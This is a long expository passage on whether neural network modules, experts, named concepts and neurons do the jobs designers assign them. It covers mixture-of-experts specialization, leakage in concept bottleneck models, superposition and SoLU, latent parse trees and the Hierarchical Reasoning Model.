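outputs = [n_y of those features, k_y copies of the identity code]

where each identity code has the value r in one position and 0 everywhere else. Jarvis and colleagues call the features compositional and the codes non-compositional.

A network can fit the training data by computing the turns from the features, the identity code, or a mixture of the two, but only the features help with a new object. Jarvis and colleagues define systematic generalization as finding and learning the part of the data that has lower rank, meaning fewer independent directions. The full data set has rank 8, so a network must be trained on all eight objects to learn it. The features alone have rank 3. Three randomly chosen objects are enough to learn that part 57 percent of the time, and four are enough 91 percent of the time. A network can learn from so few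 objects only if it learns the features separately from everything else.

To see whether it does, they followed the training of a network with one hidden layer, ŷ = W₂W₁x, from small random weights. Such a network learns in "modes", each of which links one combination of inputs to one combination of outputs. The strength π of a mode after time t is

π(t) = (λ/δ) / [1 − (1 − λ/(δπ₀))·e^(−2λt/τ)]

Here λ measures how strongly the two combinations are correlated, δ is the variance of the input combination, π₀ is the starting strength and τ sets the time scale. Each strength follows an S-shaped curve up to λ/δ, and modes with a larger λ rise sooner. These data sets have only three different values of λ:

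λ₁ = √[(k_x·r² + N)(k_y·r² + N)] / N

λ₂ = √[(k_x·r² + N)·k_y·r²] / N

λ₃ = √(k_x·k_y)·r² / N

With eight objects, three copies of the code in the input, one in the output and r = 1, the values are 1.24, 0.41 and 0.22, so the first kind of mode develops about three times as fast as the second and nearly six times as fast as the third.

The turns depend entirely on the first kind of mode, but that mode's input mixes features with identity codes. An object's identity determines its features, such as color, so the identity code also predicts the turns, and gradient descent uses both. Suppose training covers only four of the eight objects, chosen so that their features are uncorrelated. The trained network then gets 4/7 of each turn's value from the features and 3/7 from the identity codes. A new object's code never appeared in training, so the weights on that code are still close to zero, and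 the network produces only 4/7 of the correct value. A module that had received only the features would produce exactly the correct value.

Jarvis and colleagues prove that a network with one shared hidden layer never learns the systematic solution for any data set in this family. Giving the turns and the memorized behaviors separate modules helps only partly, because the module for turns still uses the identity code. That module specializes only if the designer excludes everything non-compositional from it, so that it receives only the features and produces only the turns.

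This condition is demanding because the designer has to know the right division beforehand. Their example is a module meant to recognize red. If many of its red training images contain a Ferrari logo, the module learns to detect the logo as well. If many red images have the label "car", it may respond to typical car features when the task is to find a red ball.

They also trained convolutional networks on images of three handwritten digits in a row. The networks had to name each digit and also classify the whole number as one of 1,000 categories, from 0 to 999. In a network with shared layers, learning the 1,000 categories interfered with learning the digits. With separate layers for each kind of label, the network named the digits in new images almost without error. Both sets of layers received the whole image, so separating the outputs was enough. This result is better than the linear theory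 would suggest, probably because an image has no separate input that identifies the whole number.

### Which pathway learns first

Like the modes in these equations, whole pathways through a network learn at different speeds. In *The Neural Race Reduction*, Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022) studied linear networks with gates, set in advance by the experimenters, that switch pathways on or off for each example. Each network had to connect each of M kinds of input to each of M kinds of output, which makes M² tasks. Either a dedicated pathway for every task or a hidden layer shared by many tasks could reach zero training error.

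Let P be the number of tasks that share a hidden layer. If B₁ is the strength of the input and output layers and B₂ that of the hidden layer, then

τ·dB₁/dt = (√P/M²)·B₂B₁·(S − B₂B₁²D)

τ·dB₂/dt = (P/M²)·B₁²·(S − B₂B₁²D)

S and D come from the correlations in the data, and the expression in parentheses is the remaining error. With M = 10 and equal weights, a hidden layer that serves all 100 tasks learns 100 times as fast as one that serves a single task. Little error remains by the time the dedicated pathways start to learn. Similarly, features that are learned quickly leave little error for slower features to learn from.

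If tasks have a common structure, gradient descent tends to merge them rather than give each a separate module. This defeats a plan to have one module per task, but it is what a designer wants from a part that many tasks are supposed to reuse. Saxe and colleagues found that networks reliably shared modules across tasks once training covered about 40 percent of the combinations of input and output. Networks trained on transformed images could then handle the remaining combinations nearly as well as the ones they were trained on. This required small initial weights; networks with large ones learned the training tasks but not the new combinations.

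Ordinary networks often fail to share weights between tasks that need the same operation. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, trained networks to compute a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. They then searched each trained network for the weights it needed for one of the sums. When they removed the weights an LSTM needed for a + b, its accuracy on that sum fell from 100 to 2 percent, but its accuracy on c + d stayed at 100 percent, so the LSTM had learned addition separately for each sum.

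When a network had to add or multiply through the same inputs and outputs, it did use partly separate weights for the two operations. Csordás and colleagues concluded that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the operations are. The race between pathways may help explain this. In Saxe and colleagues' networks, shared pathways dominated when each kind of input had to connect with many kinds of output. A shared pathway has much less of an advantage in the double-addition task, where each pair of numbers leads to only one output.

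Saxe and colleagues chose the gates themselves. Sandbrink, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units*, let gradient descent learn them too, and found conditions under which modules do divide up the work. Their network's output is

y = Σ c_p·W_p·x

where W_p is the weight matrix of module p and c_p is its gate. Training alternated between two tasks in long blocks, without any signal to say which task was current. In simplified form, the learning rules are

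change in W_p ∝ c_p × (error)

change in c_p ∝ (match between W_p and the error) − (penalty)

A module learns more of the current task when its gate is open, and its gate opens faster when the module matches that task better. A small initial difference between the modules can therefore grow. In early blocks, both modules relearned each task when it came up. Later, each module specialized in one task, and the gates switched between modules.

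The modules specialized when the gates learned faster than the weights and when the penalty kept the gates nonnegative and limited their overall size. Without these conditions, the same network overwrote both modules at every switch. *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (2025) links specialization to a similar difference in timing. A network with two hidden neurons specializes if one pathway finishes learning before the other begins, which unequal initial weights can cause.

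### Balancing the experts in language models

Many of the largest language models have modules of this kind. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain a router and many small networks called experts. For each token (a word or part of a word), the router scores the experts, sends the token to those with the highest scores, and adds up their weighted outputs. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has 128 experts in each such layer and uses 8 of them per token. The main purpose is to save computation, since the model can have many parameters but use only a fraction of them for each token. The word "expert" suggests that each network is also meant to specialize in a subject.

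A head start can be a problem here. An expert that the router chooses often gets more training, becomes more useful, and so gets chosen even more. To prevent this, developers usually add a load-balancing loss to the objective:

balancing loss = N·Σ f_i·P_i

N is the number of experts, f_i is the fraction of tokens that go to expert i, and P_i is the average probability that the router gives that expert. If each token goes to one expert, the loss is 1 when the load is even and N when a single expert gets everything. *Advancing Expert Specialization for Better MoE* (2025) reports that an imbalance measure for the model DeepSeek-V2-Lite settled at 6.14 without this loss and at 2.48 with it.

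According to the survey *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), the balancing loss should keep experts from falling idle and spread the work evenly over the hardware. These aims can conflict. The model may do better with uneven specialization, so giving the balancing loss too much weight interferes with learning language. Mittal and colleagues' measures also show that experts can carry equal loads without having separate jobs.

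Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Demons in the Detail* that most open-source training programs computed the load-balancing loss within each micro-batch, the handful of texts that one processor handles at a time. These texts often come from a single subject. Suppose there are two experts and two micro-batches, one of computer code and one of mathematics. If all the code goes to one expert and all the mathematics to the other, the loss over both micro-batches together is 1, the lowest possible, but the loss within each micro-batch is 2, the highest possible. Training therefore penalized specialization by subject.

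Qiu and colleagues computed the expert loads over the whole batch instead. The experts then clearly specialized in particular subjects, and the models improved. A model with 15 billion parameters rose from 48.1 to 54.3 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In a smaller model, perplexity fell from 8.167 to 8.038. To test whether the improvement came only from the better statistics of a larger batch, they also computed the loads from random samples of the whole batch, each no bigger than a micro-batch. Perplexity was 8.041, so nearly all of the gain came from the variety of the texts.

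Other models balance the load without an extra loss. They add a bias to each expert's score, lowering the bias when the expert is overloaded and raising it when the expert is underused, as *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) explains. *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026) lists DeepSeek-V3 among the models that use this method, while Qwen3 computes a balancing loss over the whole batch. It describes both approaches as producing significant specialization by subject. The bias method also needs varied batches. In Qiu and colleagues' tests, its perplexity fell from 8.521 to 8.080 when loads were computed over the whole batch instead of micro-batches.

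### What the experts specialize in

How much specialization researchers find in trained models depends on what they measure. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) compared how strongly routers favored each expert for Hebrew and for English. In a Qwen model, 56.2 percent of experts had a measurable preference for one language, compared with about a quarter in a Nemotron model. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) searched the experts for neurons associated with only one subject area. For every area and layer it studied, some experts had more than their proportional share of these neurons, though the experts themselves were mixed.

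Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) were much more skeptical in *The Illusion of Specialization*. They grouped exam questions into nine areas, such as law and chemistry, and recorded how three models routed them. In each layer, a "standing committee" of two to five experts ranked near the top for almost every area. In the layers they list in detail, these experts received 29.7 to 70.5 percent of the total routing weight. *MoE Lens* (2026) likewise found some specialization by subject but concluded that models rely mainly on a small set of experts.

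To test whether the committee mattered, Wang and colleagues suppressed its experts in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time. Accuracy fell from 39 percent to between 3 and 12 percent in the layers they highlight. They acknowledge that they did not systematically compare this with suppressing other experts. Accuracy was far below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options, and the model gave no answer in more than a third of cases, which looks more like general disruption than the loss of one ability.

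Unless stated otherwise, they recorded routing only at the last token of each question. Multiple-choice prompts often end with the same words whatever the subject, and the same experts would naturally handle those words. The committee may be real, but this measurement could easily exaggerate it.

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, suggest a way to reconcile these findings. They used a language model to describe hundreds of experts from the texts on which each contributed most, then tested the descriptions on new texts. Most experts did narrow tasks rather than covering a broad subject or detecting single words. An example is closing brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics. Such an expert works in only one kind of text, but it performs a specific operation there rather than handling the whole subject.

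Wang and colleagues' examples are consistent with this. Their committee experts handled question marks and words such as "the", "which" and "suppose", while technical terms went to many different experts. An expert that handles question words will be active in both law and chemistry, so it will look like a generalist when experts are compared by subject, even if its job is very specific.

Developers who only want to reduce computation can ignore how the experts divide the work, but it matters a great deal to someone who hopes to remove a model's knowledge of chemistry by deleting its chemistry expert. There is probably no such expert, and deleting the experts used most on chemistry questions could damage the model's answers in every other subject.

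## Do named concepts and neurons carry the meanings assigned to them?

Researchers name an expert in a language model after training, once they have worked out what it does. A designer can instead choose the names before training and train parts of the network to match them, as with the counted bags in the apple network. Concept bottleneck models do this with dozens or hundreds of named values.

### A network that has to go through named concepts

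A concept bottleneck model consists of two networks in a row. The concept predictor takes an input, such as a photograph of a bird, and outputs one value for each concept on a list, such as "black wings" or "pointed beak". The label predictor receives only these values and outputs the species. Koh and colleagues introduced the current form of the design in 2020. Researchers often test it on a set of bird photographs with 112 concepts and 200 species.

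A user can see which concepts led to an answer and can correct mistakes. If the model misses the black wings, the user sets that value to 1, and the label predictor gives a new answer. But this works properly only if the value for "black wings" carries information about black wings and nothing else. Leakage is any information a named value carries beyond what its name describes.

The values are usually probabilities between 0 and 1, which leaves plenty of room for extra information. Designers often train both networks together to minimize

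total loss = label loss + λ × concept loss

where λ sets how much the concepts count. Suppose half the birds in a data set are robins and half are cardinals, and the only concept is "red breast", which is true of both. The concept predictor could give robins 0.99 and cardinals 0.90. Both round to 1, so every concept prediction is correct, and the average concept loss is only about 0.05 higher than if both species got 0.99. But the label predictor can now tell the species apart, which reduces the label loss from 0.69 to almost nothing. Joint training favors this code unless λ is above about 14. Even then, values of 0.99 and 0.98 would also separate the birds, at about a tenth of the cost.

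### Telling odd from even without the digits

Training the networks one after the other removes this incentive, because the concept predictor never receives a signal from the label. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) that leakage happens anyway. They used images of handwritten digits, half odd and half even, with no 4s or 5s in the training or test set. They trained a concept predictor for just two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and froze it. They then trained a second network to decide from those two values whether each digit was odd or even.

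The true answer for both concepts is "no" for every image. A label predictor given the true answers would therefore receive the same input every time, so it would always give the same output and be right for half the images. The trained predictor was right for 69 percent.

The concept predictor had learned to output low values for every image, but the values still varied. Each value depends on how far the image lies from the network's boundary for the concept, so it also reflects where the image lies among the others. Mahinpei and colleagues found the direction along which the images varied most. An image's position along it correlated at −0.72 with the "4" value and −0.67 with the "5" value, and this position alone predicted whether the digit was odd or even with 86 percent accuracy.

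This is an extreme case, since a detector that has never seen a 4 can hardly detect 4s. However, leakage also occurred in a test where the network did learn its concepts. The data came from three independent numbers, and the task was to say whether at least two were positive. The model had concepts for the signs of the first two only. Those signs determine the answer when they agree, which is half the time, so a model that used nothing else could reach at most 75 percent accuracy. A jointly trained model exceeded 90 percent, while its two concept values still closely tracked the signs they were named for. Mahinpei and colleagues also added an extra unnamed value, hoping it would represent the missing third sign. It didn't do so consistently, and the named values kept leaking.

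### Rounding the concepts to yes or no

The obvious remedy for leakage is to round each value to 0 or 1 before the label predictor receives it. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, using their own version of the digit test with 3 and 4 as the missing digits. Accuracy was 67.3 percent with graded values and 50.5 percent with binary ones. In a second test, with all ten digits present, knowing whether a digit is a 3 or a 4 gives the answer for about a fifth of the images, so a model without leakage should score about 60 percent. The binary model scored 59.6 percent and the graded one 64.2 percent.

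Rounding also discards the concept predictor's uncertainty, which can help predict the class. In one of Lockhart and colleagues' artificial data sets, the concept was ambiguous for one class and clear for the other, so uncertainty about the concept was a good indicator of the class. Binary values gave only 51.9 percent accuracy. To recover the uncertainty, they ran the concept predictor many times with randomly chosen neurons switched off, rounded each result, and averaged the rounded values. This raised accuracy to 95.2 percent on the ambiguous data and left it at 50.2 percent on the digits. However, the average is a graded value, so the guarantee that comes with a single bit no longer holds.

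Making concepts binary also doesn't guarantee that they mean anything to a person, even if a model predicts well from them. Mahinpei and colleagues defined meaningless concepts by cutting the space of images at random. With 100 of these in binary form, a network could tell odd from even in a set of four digits with 78 percent accuracy. The random concepts contain information about whether a digit is odd or even, so this isn't leakage.

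### Measuring the extra information

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, turned the definition of leakage into a score. For each concept,

leakage = (I(learned value; label) − I(true concept; label)) / H(label)

where I is mutual information and H is entropy, the total uncertainty about the label. If the result is negative, the score is 0. In the test with missing digits, the label has an entropy of 1 bit and the true concept "is a 4" reveals 0 bits about it, so a learned value that reveals 0.1 bits has a leakage of 0.1. A second score measures the extra information that each value carries about the other concepts. Both scores were close to zero for models with binary concepts, while an older measure was well above zero even for those.

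Accuracy alone doesn't reveal leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on images of simple 3D shapes, one with λ = 0.1 and the other with λ = 0.01. Both predicted the concepts and the labels almost perfectly. The researchers then replaced the predicted concept values with the true ones and compared each model's label accuracy with that of a label predictor trained on true concepts. The first model matched it, but the second fell 67 percentage points short. Since the predicted concepts were already almost all correct, the replacement did little more than round each value to 0 or 1, but this rounding removed the extra information that the second model's label predictor relied on.

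Raising λ reduced leakage but never eliminated it, as one would expect from the robins and cardinals. With λ above about 10, the models could also fail to learn the task properly. Another cause of leakage is an incomplete list of concepts. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumor grade. If the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, the value for tumor grade may come to include information about the spread. A doctor who corrects the grade would then change the recommendation for a reason unrelated to the grade.

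A score of zero doesn't rule out leakage, because a learned value could lose some of the true concept's information about the label and gain an equal amount from elsewhere.

### Penalizing everything except the concept

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that leakage follows from the training objective, which requires each value to contain information about its concept but doesn't require it to exclude other information. In the worst case, a single value could encode the whole input and still meet the requirement.

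Their remedy penalizes whatever the concept does not explain. For a yes-or-no concept, the value should be 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, and the penalty grows with the squared distance from that target. Training also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the network encoded extra information as 2.9 for one kind of input and 3.1 for another, the noise would mostly hide the difference. This resembles the KL penalty in a variational autoencoder, except that the target depends on the concept.

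They measured leakage by leaving some relevant factors off the concept list and checking how much of the uncertainty about those factors the learned values removed. The table compares the ordinary model with theirs on MPI3D, a set of images with known factors such as shape and position, and on two sets of photographs.

| Data | Model | Uncertainty removed about missing factors | Concept accuracy | Label accuracy |
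|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | ordinary | 28.1% | 100% | 99.9% |
| MPI3D | weak penalty | 10.7% | 100% | 92.7% |
| MPI3D | strong penalty | 0.0% | 100% | 24.9% |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | ordinary | 18.5% | 84.8% | 73.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | strong penalty | 17.6% | 84.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds | ordinary | 3.8% | 96.3% | 77.6% |
| Birds | strong penalty | 2.4% | 95.8% | 73.5% |

On MPI3D, the penalty removed the leakage and most of the accuracy. A model with binary concepts scored 24.2 percent on the same images, so the listed concepts probably can't support accuracy much above that, and the ordinary model's near-perfect score depended on leakage. Almudévar and colleagues therefore say that the drop should not count against their method. That is fair if the purpose is to explain predictions, but a user who needs correct labels still loses accuracy.

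The results on photographs are much weaker. On CIFAR-10, even the strong penalty removed hardly any of the leakage, and it still lowered accuracy by three points. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing all leakage remains difficult on varied data. Unlike rounding, which strictly limits how much information each value can carry, a penalty only discourages leakage.

### Binary concepts that inform one another

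Most models with binary concepts treat the concepts as independent given the image, so correcting "black crown" has no effect on "black throat", although the two usually occur together. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, adds a set of profiles, each a typical combination of concepts, learned without the species labels. Suppose a bird is equally likely to fit an all-black profile, in which each part is black with probability 0.9, or a pale one, in which that probability is 0.1. The chance of a black throat is then 0.5. If the user confirms a black crown, the probability of the all-black profile rises to 0.9 by Bayes' rule, and the chance of a black throat rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

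Binary concepts usually reduce accuracy, but this more than made up for the loss. Park's model identified the species in 72.4 percent of the bird photographs, compared with 67.5 percent for a model with graded concepts and 67.3 percent for a plain binary one. After a user corrected five concepts, Park's model reached 96.9 percent and the plain binary model reached 76.8 percent.

Sharing information between concepts could have created a new source of leakage, so Park tested for it. In one test, he shuffled the concept labels among the training images and retrained the models. The labels then had no relation to their images, so a model that relied on the meaning of its concepts should do no better than chance. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the new model scored 1.0 percent, exactly chance. A "label-free" model, which gets its graded concept values from a separate system that matches images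 with text, still scored 65.3 percent, about the same as with the correct labels.

Another test gave the models the true concepts. With 50 of 143 concepts revealed on CIFAR-10, the accuracy of Park's model rose from 87.7 to 89.9 percent, while the label-free model's fell from 86.7 to 77.8 percent. Park concludes that his model shows no sign of leakage in these tests. The plain binary model also scored 1.0 percent with shuffled labels, so the lack of signs of leakage is due to the binary values rather than the profiles.

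The model takes roughly two to three times as long per training step as a plain binary model, and it depends on concept labels. With only 3 percent of those labels available on CIFAR-100, the label-free model was more accurate before any corrections, at 62.3 percent against 59.2 percent.

Neither test shows that the value for "black wings" depends on the wings. One of the profiles in Park's model groups blackbirds, a crow and a grackle, which are all uniformly black. For these birds, a concept predictor could rely on the body's color instead and still match nearly every label, just as a module for red might respond to a Ferrari logo. Rounding limits how much information a value carries, but the training data determine which information it carries.

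### Why neurons respond to several things at once

Concept bottleneck models need a list of concepts and labels, and nobody has a complete list of what a language model represents. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic instead tried to make each neuron respond to a single concept, without choosing the concepts in advance, so that people could name the neurons afterward.

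Neurons in ordinary networks often respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in an image network responded to cat heads, the fronts of cars, and paws. A leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by giving each concept a direction that involves many neurons. These directions interfere with one another, but usually only slightly when few concepts are present at once.

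Two neurons can hold three concepts this way if the directions are 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a concept, the network multiplies the neurons' values by that concept's direction and adds up the results. When only A is present, this gives 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, and a ReLU removes the negative values, leaving only A. When A and B are both present, each reads as only 0.5. The network can therefore represent a third concept, but the signals are weaker when two occur together. The first neuron's value also changes with all three concepts, so naming it after any one of them would be inaccurate.

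The sum and difference of the apple and pear counts predicted prices exactly as well as the counts themselves. Superposition may even improve prediction, because it lets a network represent more concepts. If the superposition hypothesis is right, the training objective favors neurons with mixed meanings.

### An activation function against mixing

Elhage and colleagues changed the activation function, the curved function that a layer applies to its neurons. The usual function treats each neuron separately. They replaced it with the softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

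SoLU(u) = u × softmax(u)

Here u is the list of values in the layer, and softmax turns it into positive shares that add up to 1. The share of neuron i is e^(uᵢ) divided by the sum of e^(uⱼ) over all neurons, so a large value takes most of the total and suppresses the others.

Suppose a layer has four neurons and a concept produces a signal of length 4. If the whole signal is in one neuron, u is (4, 0, 0, 0). The first neuron's share is 54.6/57.6 = 0.95, and the output is about (3.8, 0, 0, 0). If the signal is spread evenly, u is (2, 2, 2, 2), every share is 0.25, and the output is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which has a length of 1. The concentrated signal keeps 95 percent of its strength, while the spread signal keeps only 25 percent. This difference favors giving each concept its own neuron during training.

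With this change alone, the neurons seemed much easier to interpret, but the models performed only as well as ordinary ones 30 to 50 percent smaller. Adding layer normalization after the SoLU restored the performance. Layer normalization subtracts the average from a list of values and divides the result by the standard deviation, which removes any difference in overall scale. For example, (2, 1, 2, 1) and (0.2, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1) both become (1, −1, 1, −1). Layer normalization can therefore restore a signal spread across many neurons to full size after the SoLU has shrunk it.

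The algebra makes the problem clear. The denominator of the softmax is the same for every neuron in the layer, so normalization cancels it:

LN(u × softmax(u)) = LN(u × eᵘ)

The denominator let one neuron suppress another. The remaining factor, eᵘ, still exaggerates large values, so some pressure to represent each feature with a single neuron remains. But Elhage and colleagues came to believe that normalization may "allow superposition to be smuggled through in smaller activations".

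They looked for signs of this in a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", and sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted that description. After normalization, weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text. The check was informal, and the person who did the sorting knew which examples were which. But the result fits the drop and recovery in performance, and together they are moderate evidence for superposition.

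### How many neurons became readable

In the main experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained ordinary and SoLU models of five sizes, the largest with 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters. For each of 60 neurons per model, they showed evaluators text passages that strongly activated the neuron. The evaluators did not know which model a neuron came from and had a minute or two to find one rule that explained at least 80 percent of the strongest activations.

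"Softmax Linear Units" reports finding a rule for about 60 percent of SoLU neurons and 35 percent of ordinary ones in models of up to 40 layers. In the largest model, the figures were 42 and 33 percent. Normalization without the SoLU gave about half of the improvement in the one model where it was tested. Every SoLU model performed as well as an ordinary model within 5 percent of its size.

The method did make discoveries possible. In a one-layer model, one neuron responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as apparently random letters and digits. The neuron's outgoing weights raised the probability of more such text and lowered that of common English words, so there was evidence of how it affected the output as well as what activated it. In larger models, separate neurons in early layers responded to the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans. The same researchers had made almost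 no progress in understanding the early layers of ordinary models.

However, Anthropic later became more pessimistic about the measure. Strong activations can all fit one rule while weak ones do not, so a change that pushes mixed signals into weak activations will raise the score without removing the mixing. Such a change might even be harmful, because someone who looks only at the readable part could believe they understand the whole layer.

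### Separate dictionaries of features

The main alternative, apart from training networks in which most weights are zero, was to accept the mixing and undo it afterward. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained a sparse autoencoder on the neurons of a one-layer transformer. This is a separate network that learns a dictionary of features, each a pattern across many neurons, and rebuilds the layer's activity at any moment from a few of them. They found many interpretable features. The language model itself stays unchanged, so it loses no performance and its training does not reward working around the dictionary.

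*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that by mid-2024 researchers had used sparse autoencoders to extract features from models with billions of parameters. But a sparse autoencoder is also a learner, with some familiar problems. Barez and colleagues note that some of its features duplicate one another, some change with the random start of training, and some never activate, which leaves part of the interpreting tool itself unused.

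Dictionaries such as sparse autoencoders may not always be necessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features, and they used neurons directly to trace how language models compute. A short list of neurons behind one behavior is easier to test by intervention than a long one. But each neuron on the list may still have more than one meaning, because it can respond to something unrelated in other text.

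## Do learners parse, plan and reason in the parts built for it?

A named value such as "black wings" only has to represent one thing, but a parser, planner or chain of reasoning steps has to carry out a procedure, and very different procedures can produce the same answer.

### Sentence trees that match no grammar

The sentence "I saw the man with the telescope" has two meanings, depending on how its words are grouped. If "the man with the telescope" is a unit, the man has the telescope. If "saw the man" is a unit, the speaker looked through the telescope. A parse tree records this grouping. A tree-structured network merges the vectors of neighboring words and phrases in the order the tree specifies, until one vector represents the whole sentence.

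In latent tree learning, a network builds its own parse trees, and its parser learns only from the final task, without being given correct trees. By 2017, several such networks had outperformed networks that used trees from a conventional parser, which raised the possibility that they had found a better grammar. Williams, Drozdov and Bowman (2017) examined two of them in *Do latent tree learning models identify meaningful structure in sentences?* Both were trained on nearly a million sentence pairs to decide whether one sentence implied the other, contradicted it or did neither. RL-SPINN reads from left to right and chooses at each step whether to take in another word or merge the last two units. ST-Gumbel repeatedly scores every neighboring pair and merges the highest-scoring pair.

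The table compares them with networks that got their trees in other ways. Agreement is an F1 score, which is 100 when two sets of trees group the words identically.

| Source of the trees | Task accuracy (best run) | Agreement between runs | Agreement with a standard parser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parser trained on standard trees | 68.1% | 73.2 | 70.5 |
| ST-Gumbel, trained on the task | 69.5% | 49.9 | 23.7 |
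| RL-SPINN, trained on the task | 67.3% | 92.7 | 18.8 |
| Random trees | 68.0% | 32.6 | 27.0 |
| No trees (LSTM) | 69.1% | – | – |

RL-SPINN was consistent because it built almost the same trivial tree for every sentence, adding one word at a time from the left. This makes it roughly equivalent to an ordinary recurrent network. The strategy is also very easy to learn, since the parser needs only a strong bias toward merging whenever possible. The parser still ran, but almost none of its decisions depended on the words.

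ST-Gumbel did best on the task, yet its trees resembled standard parse trees less than random trees did. Its trees had some regularities, such as pairing a negation word with the word after it in about 67 percent of cases, compared with 34 percent for random trees. But they also contained units like "discussed the", which have no clear meaning. The trees were shallow, with words 4.1 merges from the top on average, compared with 5.7 for the standard parser. Williams and colleagues suggest that shallow trees may help because each word passes through fewer layers on its way to the output. If so, the network repurposes the tree to shorten computation rather than using it to group words by meaning.

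Training put little pressure on the networks to learn grammar. With trees from the standard parser, a network scored 68.2 percent, only 0.2 points more than with random trees. The gap was small partly because a recurrent layer processed the whole sentence before any merging began and could already combine information from neighboring words. Without that layer, networks scored 1.4 points higher with standard trees than with random ones. The results show that good task performance is poor evidence that a network has learned grammar. They cover only the best latent tree models of 2017, so they don't rule out that some network could learn grammar this way.

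### Hierarchies of control

In hierarchical reinforcement learning, designers split an agent that learns by trial and error into two controllers. A high-level controller chooses a subgoal every so often, such as a place to reach, and a low-level controller chooses the individual movements that should achieve it. Designers expected this split to make a good strategy easier to learn, among other benefits, because the high-level controller would make fewer decisions, each covering a longer stretch of time.

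In 2019, Nachum and colleagues tested these possible benefits of hierarchy separately on tasks that involved walking, navigation and moving objects. Most of the advantage came from better exploration. An agent that pursues one subgoal for a while covers more ground than one that picks each movement separately, so it finds rewards sooner. Agents without a hierarchy performed about as well when they used exploration methods that imitated this effect.

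The hierarchy therefore helped, but mostly not by making strategies easier to learn. The LSTM and the GRU led to a similar doubt about why memory cells work.

### Slow and fast states in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, built a network with two levels for solving puzzles. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, or HRM, has only 27 million parameters. It takes in a whole puzzle x, such as an unfinished Sudoku, and outputs a complete solution without writing any intermediate steps. In between, it repeatedly updates a fast, low-level state z_L and a slow, high-level state z_H:

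z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x), at every step

z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L), after every T steps

The released version uses T = 2 and repeats this cycle twice, so one round consists of two fast updates, a slow one, two more fast ones and another slow one. The network then reads an answer from z_H. It can continue from the same states for up to 16 rounds in total, and a learned signal determines when to stop.

Wang and colleagues took the idea from the brain, where some regions work on longer timescales than others. They meant the slow module to direct the overall strategy and the fast module to do the detailed search within it. The design also addresses the tendency of ordinary recurrent networks to settle quickly, after which further steps change almost nothing. In the HRM, each slow update gives the fast module a new context, so it has to settle again into a different state.

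The only hard constraint is the schedule in the equations, which limits how often the slow state can change. Nothing requires that state to contain a strategy. Both modules are small transformers with the same architecture, and training scores only the answer after each round.

The HRM attracted wide attention because it scored 40.3 percent on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of colored-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a transformation, which the solver must work out and apply to a new grid. Much larger language models scored lower at the time, including OpenAI's o3-mini-high at 34.5 percent.

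### Where the score came from

ARC Prize, the organization behind the benchmark, then tested which parts of the model were responsible for its performance. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025) confirmed that the model was impressive for its size, scoring 32 percent on a hidden set of puzzles. The two-level design contributed little. When the researchers replaced the HRM with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept the rest of the training procedure, the score came within about 5 percentage points of the HRM's, even though they had not tuned the transformer's settings. The HRM does more computation with the same number of parameters, which may explain part of the gap.

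Repeating the whole process mattered far more. Going from one round to two raised the score by 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled it. Most of this benefit came from training. A model trained with up to 16 rounds but tested with only one scored more than 15 points higher than a model trained with one round. The main effect of the rounds was to produce better parameters, although they look like a way to spend longer on a difficult puzzle. In its review of the 2025 competition, ARC Prize again credited refinement loops with a key role in training very small networks.

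The analysis also suggests that much of the search for a puzzle's rule happens while gradient descent adjusts the parameters, rather than in the slow and fast states afterward. When the HRM has to answer, it receives the new grid and an identification number but not the puzzle's worked examples, so it must have learned during training which transformation belongs to that number. It can't attempt a puzzle whose number it has never seen. When ARC Prize trained the model only on the examples from the 400 test puzzles, leaving out 560 others, it still scored 31 percent, compared with 41 percent in the original setup.

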